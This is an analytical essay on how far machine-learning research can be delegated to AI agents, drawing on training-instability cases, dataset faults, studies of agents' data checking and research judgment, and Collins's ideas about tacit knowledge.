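*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of a 375-billion-parameter model, gives the clearest account of where automation stops. A program monitored the loss and restarted the run from the latest checkpoint after a spike. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Restarting from step 199,500 did not help, and the run got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. Around step 200,520, the program restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked.

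The team kept this loop deliberately because repeated failures at one step suggest that the checkpoint itself may be unhealthy. An engineer then decides how far back to go. Over the whole run, engineers went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, for this or other reasons. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps.

A program may be able to make this decision by going back 500 steps after the first failure and doubling the distance after each further failure. On its fourth attempt it would go back 4,000 steps, more than the 3,500 that the first case needed. An engineer might still do better by noticing that the cause was a damaged file or a failing machine.

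Much of K2-Horizon's instability happened during stretches of training that the team later discarded, so it never affected the final model. K2-V2's published loss curve also leaves out discarded stretches, and a newcomer who sees only a curve like that will underestimate how hard the run was. The count of 40 rollbacks is close to the second-order measure of skill that Collins wanted scientists to publish.

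### New models, new failures

The history of QK-Clip gives some reason for optimism about delegation, because researchers turned know-how about a recurring failure into a formula and then into a program. But Kimi K2 needed a new remedy partly because it used a new optimizer and a different attention design. Teams also have more reason to publish a remedy that worked than a failure they never understood, so published accounts probably make this progress look smoother than it was.

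Muon caused a different problem in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), where one of its calculations was sensitive to rounding and produced occasional spikes. The team also found that some experts had stopped contributing, even though the router's statistics looked normal. Detailed monitoring caught these problems early, and the finished run had a single spike.

DeepSeek had loss spikes that kept returning after rollbacks. *DeepSeek-V4* traces them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy chooses each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. The training program turns this on automatically after a spike and turns it off later. Another remedy limits certain values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. Both worked, but DeepSeek calls the reasons an "open question". A remedy can be automated before anyone can explain why it works,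 but here, as with PaLM's skipped batches, an agent could apply it without being able to tell when it will stop working.

An agent can also apply a well-understood remedy incorrectly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs in which too many tokens went to a few experts and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and making two other targeted changes did not fix the problem. The team also adopted the z-loss penalty, but a bug in the training code set its weight to 0, so it had no effect. A researcher can ask in the task description for the size of the penalty to be logged at every step, which would expose such a bug.

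When no remedy exists, a team has to test possible causes one at a time. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mostly with 4-bit numbers. This format is unusually coarse, so it was an obvious possible cause when training diverged. The team resumed training from a checkpoint at 16 trillion tokens, using 16-bit numbers instead. The loss diverged in much the same way, so the 4-bit format was not the main cause.

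An agent with permission to use the cluster could run the same experiment. But even NVIDIA's shorter comparisons between the two formats took 74 billion tokens each, about 0.4% of the whole run, so the agent could not test every possible cause. It would need a way to choose which to test first, and the published remedies and the team's notes may not help much with a failure that nobody has seen before.

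## Knowing the oddities of a dataset

Mellum2's developers were able to find repetitive text in their training data because it caused two early loss spikes. Most faults in training data cause no spike, and the dataset's description seldom mentions them. A typical description gives the number of tokens, the sources and the filters, because the dataset's owner chose those. Trouble often comes from things nobody chose, such as the order of documents in a file or a test question accidentally included in a download.

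### How data faults reach the model

If many batches in a row come from one kind of text, the model drifts towards that text and later has to drift back.

Duplicates give a document extra weight. Suppose one document in every thousand appears 100 times and the rest appear once. The copies then make up

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100}{0.001 \times 100 + 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

of the training data. Developers delete most duplicates from large web collections, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates remain. It also cites an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating a small fraction of the data made models worse at predicting held-out text.

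*Gaperon* (2025), a report on English and French models, describes repeating certain documents on purpose, but the team's program wrote the copies one after another. The shuffling picked files at random without changing the order inside each file, so the model was trained on the same document several times in a row. The team noticed this by looking at the data.

A model also learns any formatting remnants in its training text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes image captions that another model had rewritten. Some still contained pieces of the rewriting instructions, and the trained model occasionally reproduced them. The opposite mistake is to remove text the model needs. According to jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), SmolLM3's developers accidentally stripped the custom system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) from their training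 examples. The error did not show up in standard metrics, and the developers found it by chatting with the model.

Wrong labels do damage in less direct ways. If a team plans to take 2% of its training text from one language, but half the documents labelled as that language are in another, the model trains on only half as much of that language as the team intended. In a test set, a wrong answer key lowers a model's score for answering correctly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose makers tried to filter out unreliable tasks, still contained faulty ones.

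Test questions that leak into the training data usually raise a model's score without making it better at anything else.

### BloombergGPT's date order

*BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper on Bloomberg's 50-billion-parameter model for finance, includes an unusually frank account of the model's training. In the first run, the team fed the model its data month by month, starting with 2007, so that newer facts would override older ones. They measured the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) on text from 2022, so they expected it to start well above the training loss.

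After a week, both losses had almost stopped falling. The gap might have closed as the training text approached 2022. But the training loss now depended on how predictable each month's text was as well as on how good the model was, so the team would have had to train for many steps without a reliable way to detect problems. They shuffled the data instead of keeping it in date order and started again. The validation loss then improved much faster.

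The team wrote that they could not tell whether the date order had done any harm. The new run had problems of its own, and while investigating them they found a bug in the training code that might have contributed to the first plateau.

The team knew about the date order because they had chosen it. Mismatched salience would become a problem if they gave the logs to someone else. An agent asked to explain the plateau without being told about the order would see a validation loss far above the training loss and might reasonably blame memorization. One sentence in the task description would prevent this, but the team might not think to include it because they already know about the order.

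The validation text caused a second puzzle late in the successful run, when the validation loss stopped improving for a week. All of the validation text came from July 2022, so the team built a second set from shuffled training data that the model had not yet read. Between steps 115,500 and 133,200, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 8.30 to 8.35 on the July text but fell from 8.43 to 8.38 on the mixed text, so whether the model seemed to be improving depended on which text was used. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 38.8% to 37.0%, so the problem was probably not just that the July text was unusual.

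### Marin's shuffle and a leaked test

Marin, a laboratory that develops open models in public, had two data problems in the last phase of training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Near step 190,000 of 192,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss did not change. If the model had become unstable, both losses should have risen. The team had seen such shifts before when they changed the mixture of training data, but this time nobody had changed it.

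They had already begun to wonder about their shuffling. For a dataset of $N$ items, the program chose which item to read at position $x$ with the formula

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, so that every item comes up exactly once. The method is cheap because the program doesn't have to store a shuffled list. But some values of $a$ barely shuffle anything. With $N = 1{,}000$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the program reads items 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 999, then continues from 2. If the items are in order of website, the model goes through all the websites in order three times.

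Marin replaced the formula with a Feistel network, which splits the binary digits of an item's number into two halves, $l$ and $r$, and repeats

$$(l, r) \rightarrow (r,\ l \oplus F(r, k))$$

several times. $F$ scrambles $r$ using a key $k$, and $\oplus$ flips the digits of $l$ wherever $F$'s output has a 1. Each round is reversible, so the program never loses or repeats an item, but neighbours end up far apart. The team went back to step 160,000 and trained again, and the shift did not return. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model.

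That attempt had also scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score looked much more reasonable with a different prompt format, so the team investigated further and found GSM8K's test questions in the training data. The leaked copies lacked the calculator notes that appear in the standard version of the test. Marin thinks the leak lowered the score because the model had learned the questions so well without the notes that it did worse when they were present.

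Somebody at Marin had already changed the preparation script to drop the file with the test questions, but the cluster still had a copy of the dataset from before the change. This is another case of mismatched salience, because whoever changed the script knew about the file but had no particular reason to warn people using an old copy. The shuffle is closer to unrecognized knowledge. Its formula worked acceptably only when the value of $a$ happened to suit the stored order, and the team had not realized how much this mattered.

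The second attempt scored 69.1% on GSM8K, up from 54.7% for the first. But Marin had replaced both the shuffle and much of the mathematics data. The first attempt had also done badly on another mathematics test, which the team had no reason to think had leaked. The leak may therefore explain only part of the low GSM8K score.

### The files that Apertus left out

Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre. In 2026, the team continued training their 8-billion-parameter model to handle images and audio as well. The first run made the model worse at text, and although the loss on text eventually recovered, the test scores did not.

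There were several plausible causes. The team had doubled the peak learning rate because small experiments favoured it, and the images and audio might have interfered with what the model knew about text. The launch scripts had also left out the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The scripts missed these files because team members kept parts of the data in their personal directories and no single list covered all of it.

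Xu and colleagues restarted the run with the complete data and the original learning rate, and the text scores recovered by the next stage. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the missing files. The text loss still rose slowly in the new run, which they attribute mainly to raising the learning rate again after the model's earlier training had ended at a low one.

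Each member presumably knew where their own files were and had no reason to think the scripts lacked those locations. This is an example of mismatched salience in Collins's 2001 list. In his later classification, it resembles the case of the warehouseman who can find every part but has no catalogue. Listing the file locations here would have taken little effort.

### Reading more than a person can

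If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of documents, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ random documents is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one document in a thousand has a fault, a person who reads 100 documents has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and an agent that reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. But a random sample would not have revealed Marin's problem or Gaperon's, because sampling destroys the order of the documents. To find problems like these, the agent has to read the batches as the model receives them.

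*No Second Run* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter model whose training data had 1,053 subsets, which came from six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. Agents collected strange outputs from trial versions of the model, wrote programs to search all the subsets for similar text, and checked the intermediate files to find the stage responsible.

| What the model did | What the agents found |
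|---|---|
| Given the word "deepseek", it produced what looked like a secret access key and then repeated a block of settings | Poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data |
| Asked for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a quiz about whether a sentence made sense | Poorly filtered synthetic data in part of an open question-and-answer collection, which contained a large number of these questions |
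| Given a "New Example" heading, it wrote division problems without stopping | A synthetic-data prompt that produced nearly identical examples |

People decided which problems to investigate first and whether to approve each fix. The developers say they completed five diagnoses across data, code and settings in about a month, and that such work can otherwise take months, but they did not run a comparison. The agents also started from a strange output, which is much easier than opening a dataset and noticing that something is wrong with it.

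To notice a fault unprompted, an agent needs to know what is normal for the data's source and purpose. A repeated block of settings is normal in a software project but harmful in training text. But some repetition is intended. Marin deliberately repeated a dataset called FLAN ten times, so an agent that removed every duplicate would have removed the copies Marin wanted.

*DataSage* (2025) describes a simpler failure, in which a data-analysis agent attributed a sharp early-February drop in sales in northern China to random variation. The Lunar New Year holiday is an obvious possible explanation, and language models' training data certainly covers it. Anyone who had worked with Chinese sales figures for a year would probably have thought of it first.

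*Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) is an attempt to put some of this judgment in writing. Its prompt gives a model a list of common problems and instructions to read raw samples and identify what doesn't belong in good training data. This may help with faults that would look wrong in any dataset, but the prompt can't include the reason for Marin's ten copies of FLAN unless someone at Marin adds it.

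### Finding faults without being told to look

Researchers have only recently begun to test this. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) observes that earlier competition-style benchmarks focused on building better features and models and neglected the quality of the training data. *RADAR* (2025) asks models ordinary questions about tables with planted faults, to test whether the models detect and correct for the faults without a hint.

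*AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents identical tool responses, some of them faulty. All five did worst when the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, which are faults that produce no error message. The best agent overall, which used DeepSeek, scored 29 out of 40 on these faults and 76 out of 80 on everything else. The weakest, which used Llama, scored 13 out of 40 and 64 out of 80.

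In one task, five agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents reported it as current. The other two read the year in the response and gave a more recent figure. The tool gave all five the year, so the three that failed did not need a longer description of the data.

An agent may also answer questions about a dataset without using it. *DSGym* (2026) withheld the data files from agents answering questions about them. Performance fell by only 40.5% on one benchmark and 44.4% on another, though it fell by 86.8% on a third. The agents must have guessed or remembered many of the answers. An agent that can answer this way has less reason to notice that a file is wrong.

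Models do better when someone tells them what to check, at least for some faults. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, put wrong brand names into a set of 500 Amazon listings. A language model had an F1 score of 0.833 at finding them, and a simple rule had 0.721. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. The model could use what it knew about which brands make which products. Such knowledge helps less in matching records of the same product, where the model scored 0.948 and the rule 0.950.

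These experiments used tables, listings and tool responses. None of them tested whether an agent doing some other job, such as explaining a bad run, would point out a fault planted in a language model's training data, so they are only indirect evidence about the Marin and Apertus cases. The results from *AgentCheck* still suggest that a researcher shouldn't assume a dataset is fine because an agent hasn't mentioned a problem with it.

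### What written documentation would have prevented

Dataset documentation is good at recording where text came from and what its owner deliberately did to it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites audits that examined the text itself and found what broad descriptions had not covered, including unexpected sources and leaked benchmarks in C4, a widely used web collection, and mislabelled languages in multilingual collections.

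| Case | Would documentation have helped? |
|---|---|
| BloombergGPT's date order | It would explain the loss gap to a newcomer, but the team already knew the order and could not tell whether it did harm |
| Marin's shuffle | Only if it recorded the stored order and a reader connected that with the formula |
| Marin's leaked test | A list of files would have exposed it, provided someone made the list from the old copy on the cluster |
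| Apertus's missing files | Yes, if the launch script had checked the files against a complete list |
| Apertus's captions | Partly: with the rewriting prompt on record, anyone could have searched the captions for pieces of it |

Documentation would clearly have helped only with the missing files, and only if a program had used the list. In the leaked-test case, an accurate description of the current script could have made things worse, because readers would have believed that the test questions were gone. Generating documentation from the files themselves avoids this problem, and an agent can easily write a program to do it.

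Even a complete list of files doesn't determine what data the model is trained on. Near the end of one stage of training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, some datasets ran out, and the mixture moved away from the planned percentages. The loss rose slightly. An agent investigating that rise would need the data loader's count of what it had served, because the published percentages describe the plan.

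## Judging whether a research result is good

The Apertus team knew its restart had worked because the test scores recovered. Many research tasks end without such a clear sign, so somebody has to decide whether the result is right and whether it matters. An agent can make that decision from its task description only if the researcher can write a test of success in advance.

### What a success test can cover

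"Lower loss at equal compute" is one of the easiest research goals to test. Training a language model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a program can check that two runs cost the same and then compare their losses on the same held-out text. If the final losses of identical runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard deviation of

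$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the standard deviation between runs is $s = 0.01$ and each method is run three times, the standard error of the difference between the two mean scores is about 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of 0.03. An agent can apply this test any number of times without asking anyone.

It is harder to write a test for whether a new method was compared fairly with the baseline, the older method it has to beat. Suppose an agent tries 20 settings of its new method and only one of the old. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of the 20 runs will on average have a loss about $1.87s$ (here 0.019) below that of a typical run. The researcher can demand the same number of attempts for both methods, but the agent could still search a range of learning rates that suits only the new one. An experienced reviewer might spot this at once, but would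 struggle to list in advance every way a comparison can be unfair.

Explanations are even harder to judge. If an agent blames a bad run on a high learning rate, the task description could require it to show that lowering the rate closes the gap. But a lower rate usually helps healthy runs too, so passing this test would not show that the high rate caused the problem. Whether a result is worth building on also depends partly on what other researchers later do with it, which nobody knows when the agent finishes.

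### The experimenters' regress

When nobody knows the right outcome, people can also disagree about whether an experiment was done competently. Collins called this the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order*. Physicists need to check whether a detector gives the right result to know that it works, but they need a working detector to learn what the right result is.

His best-known example is Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported around 1970 that his large metal bars were picking up gravitational waves. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. Those failures counted against Weber only if the other detectors were good enough, which was part of the dispute. The laser builders could tell whether they had succeeded, because everyone agreed on what a working laser should do. The Glasgow group's position was more like that of Weber's critics, since its low readings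 could have meant either that its apparatus was poor or that the Russian claim was exaggerated.

The same problem arises when an agent reports that a new optimizer doesn't help. The report may be right, or the agent may have tuned the optimizer badly. Whether a researcher accepts the report or suspects the tuning will depend on whether they already believed in the optimizer.

The researcher can check a negative result for a new optimizer by asking the agent to use the same setup to test a change already known to lower the loss. The negative result means little if the setup misses this known improvement. If the setup detects it, the negative result deserves more weight, although the new optimizer may need tuning that the familiar change did not.

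### A paper that physicists ignored

Scientists also have to decide which claims deserve an experiment. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists make this decision using knowledge that language models cannot access. Their main case is a physics professor's paper attacking the standard way of detecting gravitational waves, which uses laser beams travelling through a vacuum. Collins sent the paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up.

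They would not, although one of them said that the author "knows how to write a scientific paper." Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field into eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and he had few scientific accomplishments. The journal's authors seemed mostly to cite each other. The style was wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause physicists considered long dead. Collins added that training directs scientists' attention towards some work and away from the rest.

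Collins and Thorne hold that nearly all of these criteria are tacit, and that physicists acquire them by talking within small groups of experts. Language models learn mainly from written text and don't take part in these conversations. The problem should be worst for new ideas, because people discuss them before writing much about them.

The physicists' reasons support this less than they may appear to. An author's publication record and a journal's citation pattern are both written down, so a program could look them up. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from text alone, but object that such statistics would rule out radical innovation from the start. The physicists' reason "I have never heard of him" has the same bias, and one physicist acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. The stronger part of Collins and Thorne's reply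 is that physicists sometimes make exceptions. They considered a later, implausible claim by Weber about the sensitivity of his detectors because he had earned respect.

### The Monty Hall test

Collins and Thorne also tested language models on a modified version of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The first choice has a 1 in 3 chance of holding the car, so the remaining box has a 2 in 3 chance and the contestant should switch.

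In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor may well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Keeping the first box gives a 2 in 3 chance of a goat, so the best answer may be to stay.

In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models this question, including ChatGPT 4o, o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and an unspecified version of Claude. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that the goat might be worth more. All ten people whose answers they kept considered that possibility.

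Collins and Thorne attribute the difference to what people have written down. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors that let the contestant see the car. It later succeeded, presumably because people had discussed that version online or developers had corrected the model. Collins and Thorne expect the same to happen with the apocalypse version. They accept that better designs and training can improve models, but argue that much of the apparent gain comes from people writing down more solutions, and conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans, not the LLMs."

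The comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne discarded 4 of 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. Even if none of those four people thought of the goat's value, 10 out of 14 is still far above 0 out of 20. But the people had also just heard the ordinary puzzle and its solution, which probably encouraged them to look for what had changed. A model that assumed the car was still the prize was following the game's usual convention.

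Their paper also contains a counterexample. Collins invented a version in which the goats soil the floor on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. The paper calls this a puzzle. The result suggests that the model could sometimes work out a variation that nobody had discussed.

Their prediction also cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If later models mention the goat's value, their training data may have included this puzzle, or they may have become better at noticing such things. A fairer test would compare newer and older models on many unpublished variations.

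### What a laboratory can record

A model may be able to infer the judgment behind a conversation even if the conversation is not in its training text. Judgments leave written traces even when nobody records the reasons, such as a paper that nobody cites, a project that ends after a month, or a reviewer's request for another baseline.

Laboratories can also record the conversations. Collins and Thorne treat emails and texts between people who already know each other as a continuation of speech, and a machine-learning team produces plenty of both. They worry that adding speech to training data without the boundaries around expert groups would let in many unreliable claims. A team's own archive largely avoids this problem because the team has already chosen its members. Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as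 Collins did for 45 years. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

There is early evidence that recorded experience helps models predict research results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests how well models predict the outcomes of changes to AI experiments, using over 2,600 records from nine research settings. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new changes in the same setting. It could help more than switching to a different model. But the records took more than 171,000 hours on H100 processors to produce, or about 66 hours each, so a small team could not build such an archive quickly. The records also contain measured outcomes, and may never include a team's view of which outcomes mattered.

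### Two papers that their graders rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested research judgment more directly by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model has shifted. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and web access. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

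The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although people had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent had picked its personality traits by hand, justified its small training set poorly and used a measure that might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed there. This is another case of the experimenters' regress, because the failures could mean that there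 was no signal to find, as the agent concluded, or that the agent hadn't searched well enough, as Nguyen thought.

The agents had much of this criticism in writing before they finished. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, told one agent that six failed statistics did not rule out an advantage. The reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews mixed the most damaging faults with many minor ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. Knowing the criteria was not enough, because someone still had to recognize which objection made the paper worthless.

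We can't tell whether tacit knowledge would have supplied that. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became stuck on an early idea. The rejections also don't show that the AI reviewers have good judgment, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected these two papers too.

Two cases give little information about how often agents would fail. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each question, it fails twice with probability $(1-p)^2$. This falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 78%, so two failures are weak evidence against a success rate of 50%. Another run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. This makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them, but the run did not add a new question.

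The grading has its own weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. Conference reviewing is also erratic, and two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these were not borderline papers, and the graders gave specific reasons that other experts can check. The study is good evidence that capable engineering can coexist with poor research judgment, but much weaker evidence about how common this is.

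### Training models on past judgments

Other researchers have trained models on large numbers of past outcomes instead of describing good research to them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, removed the results and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. The 1,585 test pairs each included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

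Two studies trained models using the research community's reactions as the right answer. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four journal tiers a research idea was published in. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained theirs to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations.

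| What the model had to predict | Chance | Trained model | General-purpose models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two AI ideas, full test (Wen and colleagues) | 50% | 77% | 52% (GPT-4.1) | Not tested |
| Better of two AI ideas, 45 harder pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 50% | 64.4% | Not reported | 48.9% |
| Journal tier in management research (Gong and colleagues) | 25% | 59.2% | 31.1% (average of 11) | 41.6% |
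| More cited of two papers (Tong and colleagues) | 50% | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | Not tested |

The first result is the most relevant to delegation because it concerns whether an idea works. Of the 45 harder pairs, the trained system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right. Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have given 27 correct answers, so the system's lead over the best people was small. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and had not practised on thousands of examples with answers.

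Authors usually publish a method because it beat the alternatives, so a model might learn to recognize the authors' own method instead of judging whether it would work. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. Accuracy did not depend much on which idea was newer, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it. But they could not rule out every shortcut. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but inconclusive.

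In this experiment, the model reached 77% when trained on the answers alone, but only 48% when also trained on explanations it had generated itself. Gong and colleagues got 40.3% from a model trained to reason in words, which was lower than all their models trained directly on journal tiers. But Wen and colleagues suspect that their model's explanations were simply poor, and the citation model of Tong and colleagues does reason in words before it answers, so these results don't establish that research judgment is hard to put into words.

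Gong and colleagues go further and claim to have made Collins's collective tacit knowledge "computationally accessible". Their models learned something about a community's decisions that general-purpose models did not get from detailed instructions. But they were trained to predict a journal's standing, which is only a stand-in for merit. *Merit or networks?* (2026) makes this limit explicit for a similar system. Even if no test paper has leaked into the training data, a model trained on journal tiers predicts where papers get published, so its predictions include any bias in that process.

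Standards also change over time. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, compared with 58.3% for the same design trained on newer ones. The model trained on older papers rated too many ideas as exceptional because journals had become harder to get into. This partly supports Collins's view that collective knowledge depends on taking part in a community, though a model may be able to keep up through regular retraining instead.

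How much special training helps depends on the target. GPT-5.4 Thinking nearly matched the specialized citation model overall and beat it in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. Popular topics also attract more citations, so none of these scores shows that a model would choose the right next experiment for a particular team. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat leading general ones, but does not show how much they would help someone choosing ideas in practice. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), several models could distinguish articles that experts recommended from articles they did not, but all struggled to rank the good ones.

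### How much of a preference fits into words

A researcher who delegates a judgment would like to know how much of it a list of criteria can convey. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this with 2.8 million texts and people's recorded reactions to them, such as accepting a paper or upvoting a story. They divide a preference into four parts:

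$$P = V + A + T + \epsilon$$

$V$ is what a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. $A$ is what someone can put into words for a language model to judge, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable baselines. $T$ is whatever else a model can learn directly from the texts and reactions, and $\epsilon$ is noise and personal taste.

To estimate the parts, the researchers compared a model that saw only scores on the criteria with one that also learned from the full texts. They measured each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that words can capture is

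$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria accounted for $0.165/0.292$, or about 57%, of the full model's margin above 0.5. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group people had favoured, the full model was right about twice as often as the criteria model for acceptance and more than four times as often for citations.

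Written criteria were incomplete even for tasks that look easy to check. In software, where one task was to predict whether a project would accept a proposed change, the criteria did not account for up to 28% of the predictable preference. An agent whose code passes every test may still submit a change the project's maintainers don't want.

Spangher and colleagues searched for missing criteria, improved the wording and tried stronger models as judges, but the gaps remained. They don't claim that the gaps are tacit knowledge, since some may reflect missing context. Human readers often found novelty in the texts with the largest gaps. A judge that reads one paper in isolation can have a clear definition of "novel" but lack the information about other papers needed to apply it, whereas the full model had trained on many of those papers.

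The researchers suggest relying on written criteria where the gap is small and considering human judgment where it is large. But a large gap in this study also means that a model learned something from examples that the criteria missed, so it can equally justify training a model on past decisions. A single team would have difficulty finding enough of those decisions. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of ideas, and Gong and colleagues used between about 2,100 and 5,600 papers in each field. A team that decides once a week which result to build on makes about 50 such decisions a year.

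## How much longer instructions help an agent

A team with too few past decisions to train a model on will mostly have to write its knowledge down. Researchers can measure how much this helps by giving an agent the same task with a sentence, a page or a full manual of instructions and comparing the results. If more text brings the agent up to an expert's level, the agent lacked only knowledge that could be written down. If a gap remains, the rest of the knowledge may be tacit, or the agent may be unable to do the work however well someone explains it.

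### Separating tacit knowledge from lack of ability

Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of a team's tasks with a short description and 50% with a long one, while members of the team succeed at 90%. The longer description has closed

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx 43\%$$

of the gap. As in the proposed test of diagnosis, competent outsiders can help explain the other 57%. If they succeed at 85% of the tasks with the long description, the agent mostly lacks ability. If they succeed at only 55%, the text is probably missing something that the team knows.

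The outsiders could then spend a few weeks working beside the team. If their success rate rises to 85%, they have learned something that the description lacked. Some of this may be plain facts that nobody thought to write down, so the outsiders should add everything they learned to the description and have a new group try the task with it. If the new group does just as well, the missing knowledge could be written down. Tacit knowledge becomes the best explanation if new groups still do worse after several rewrites, while people who work beside the team keep improving.

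The experiment needs some controls. The writer of the description should not have seen the solution, because they might give it away. The agent should get the same number of attempts with each version of the description. Testing the agent with a text of equal length on another subject would show whether length alone distracts it.

### Hints for a known improvement

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what the expert changed.

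Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 of the earlier records into tasks. The agent receives the previous record's program and tries to match the speed of the next one. If the old program takes $t_{\text{old}}$ seconds, the next record $t_{\text{new}}$ and the agent's program $t_{\text{agent}}$, the agent has recovered

$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

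of the speed-up. An agent that gets a 300-second program down to 276 seconds, when the human record was 240, has recovered 40%.

The agents got either no hint or one or more of three kinds of hint: pseudocode (a code-like outline of the new program), a prose description, and a write-up in the style of a short paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average. The next table shows the average share recovered with hints. Each range covers five ways of organizing the agent's search for a solution.

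| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
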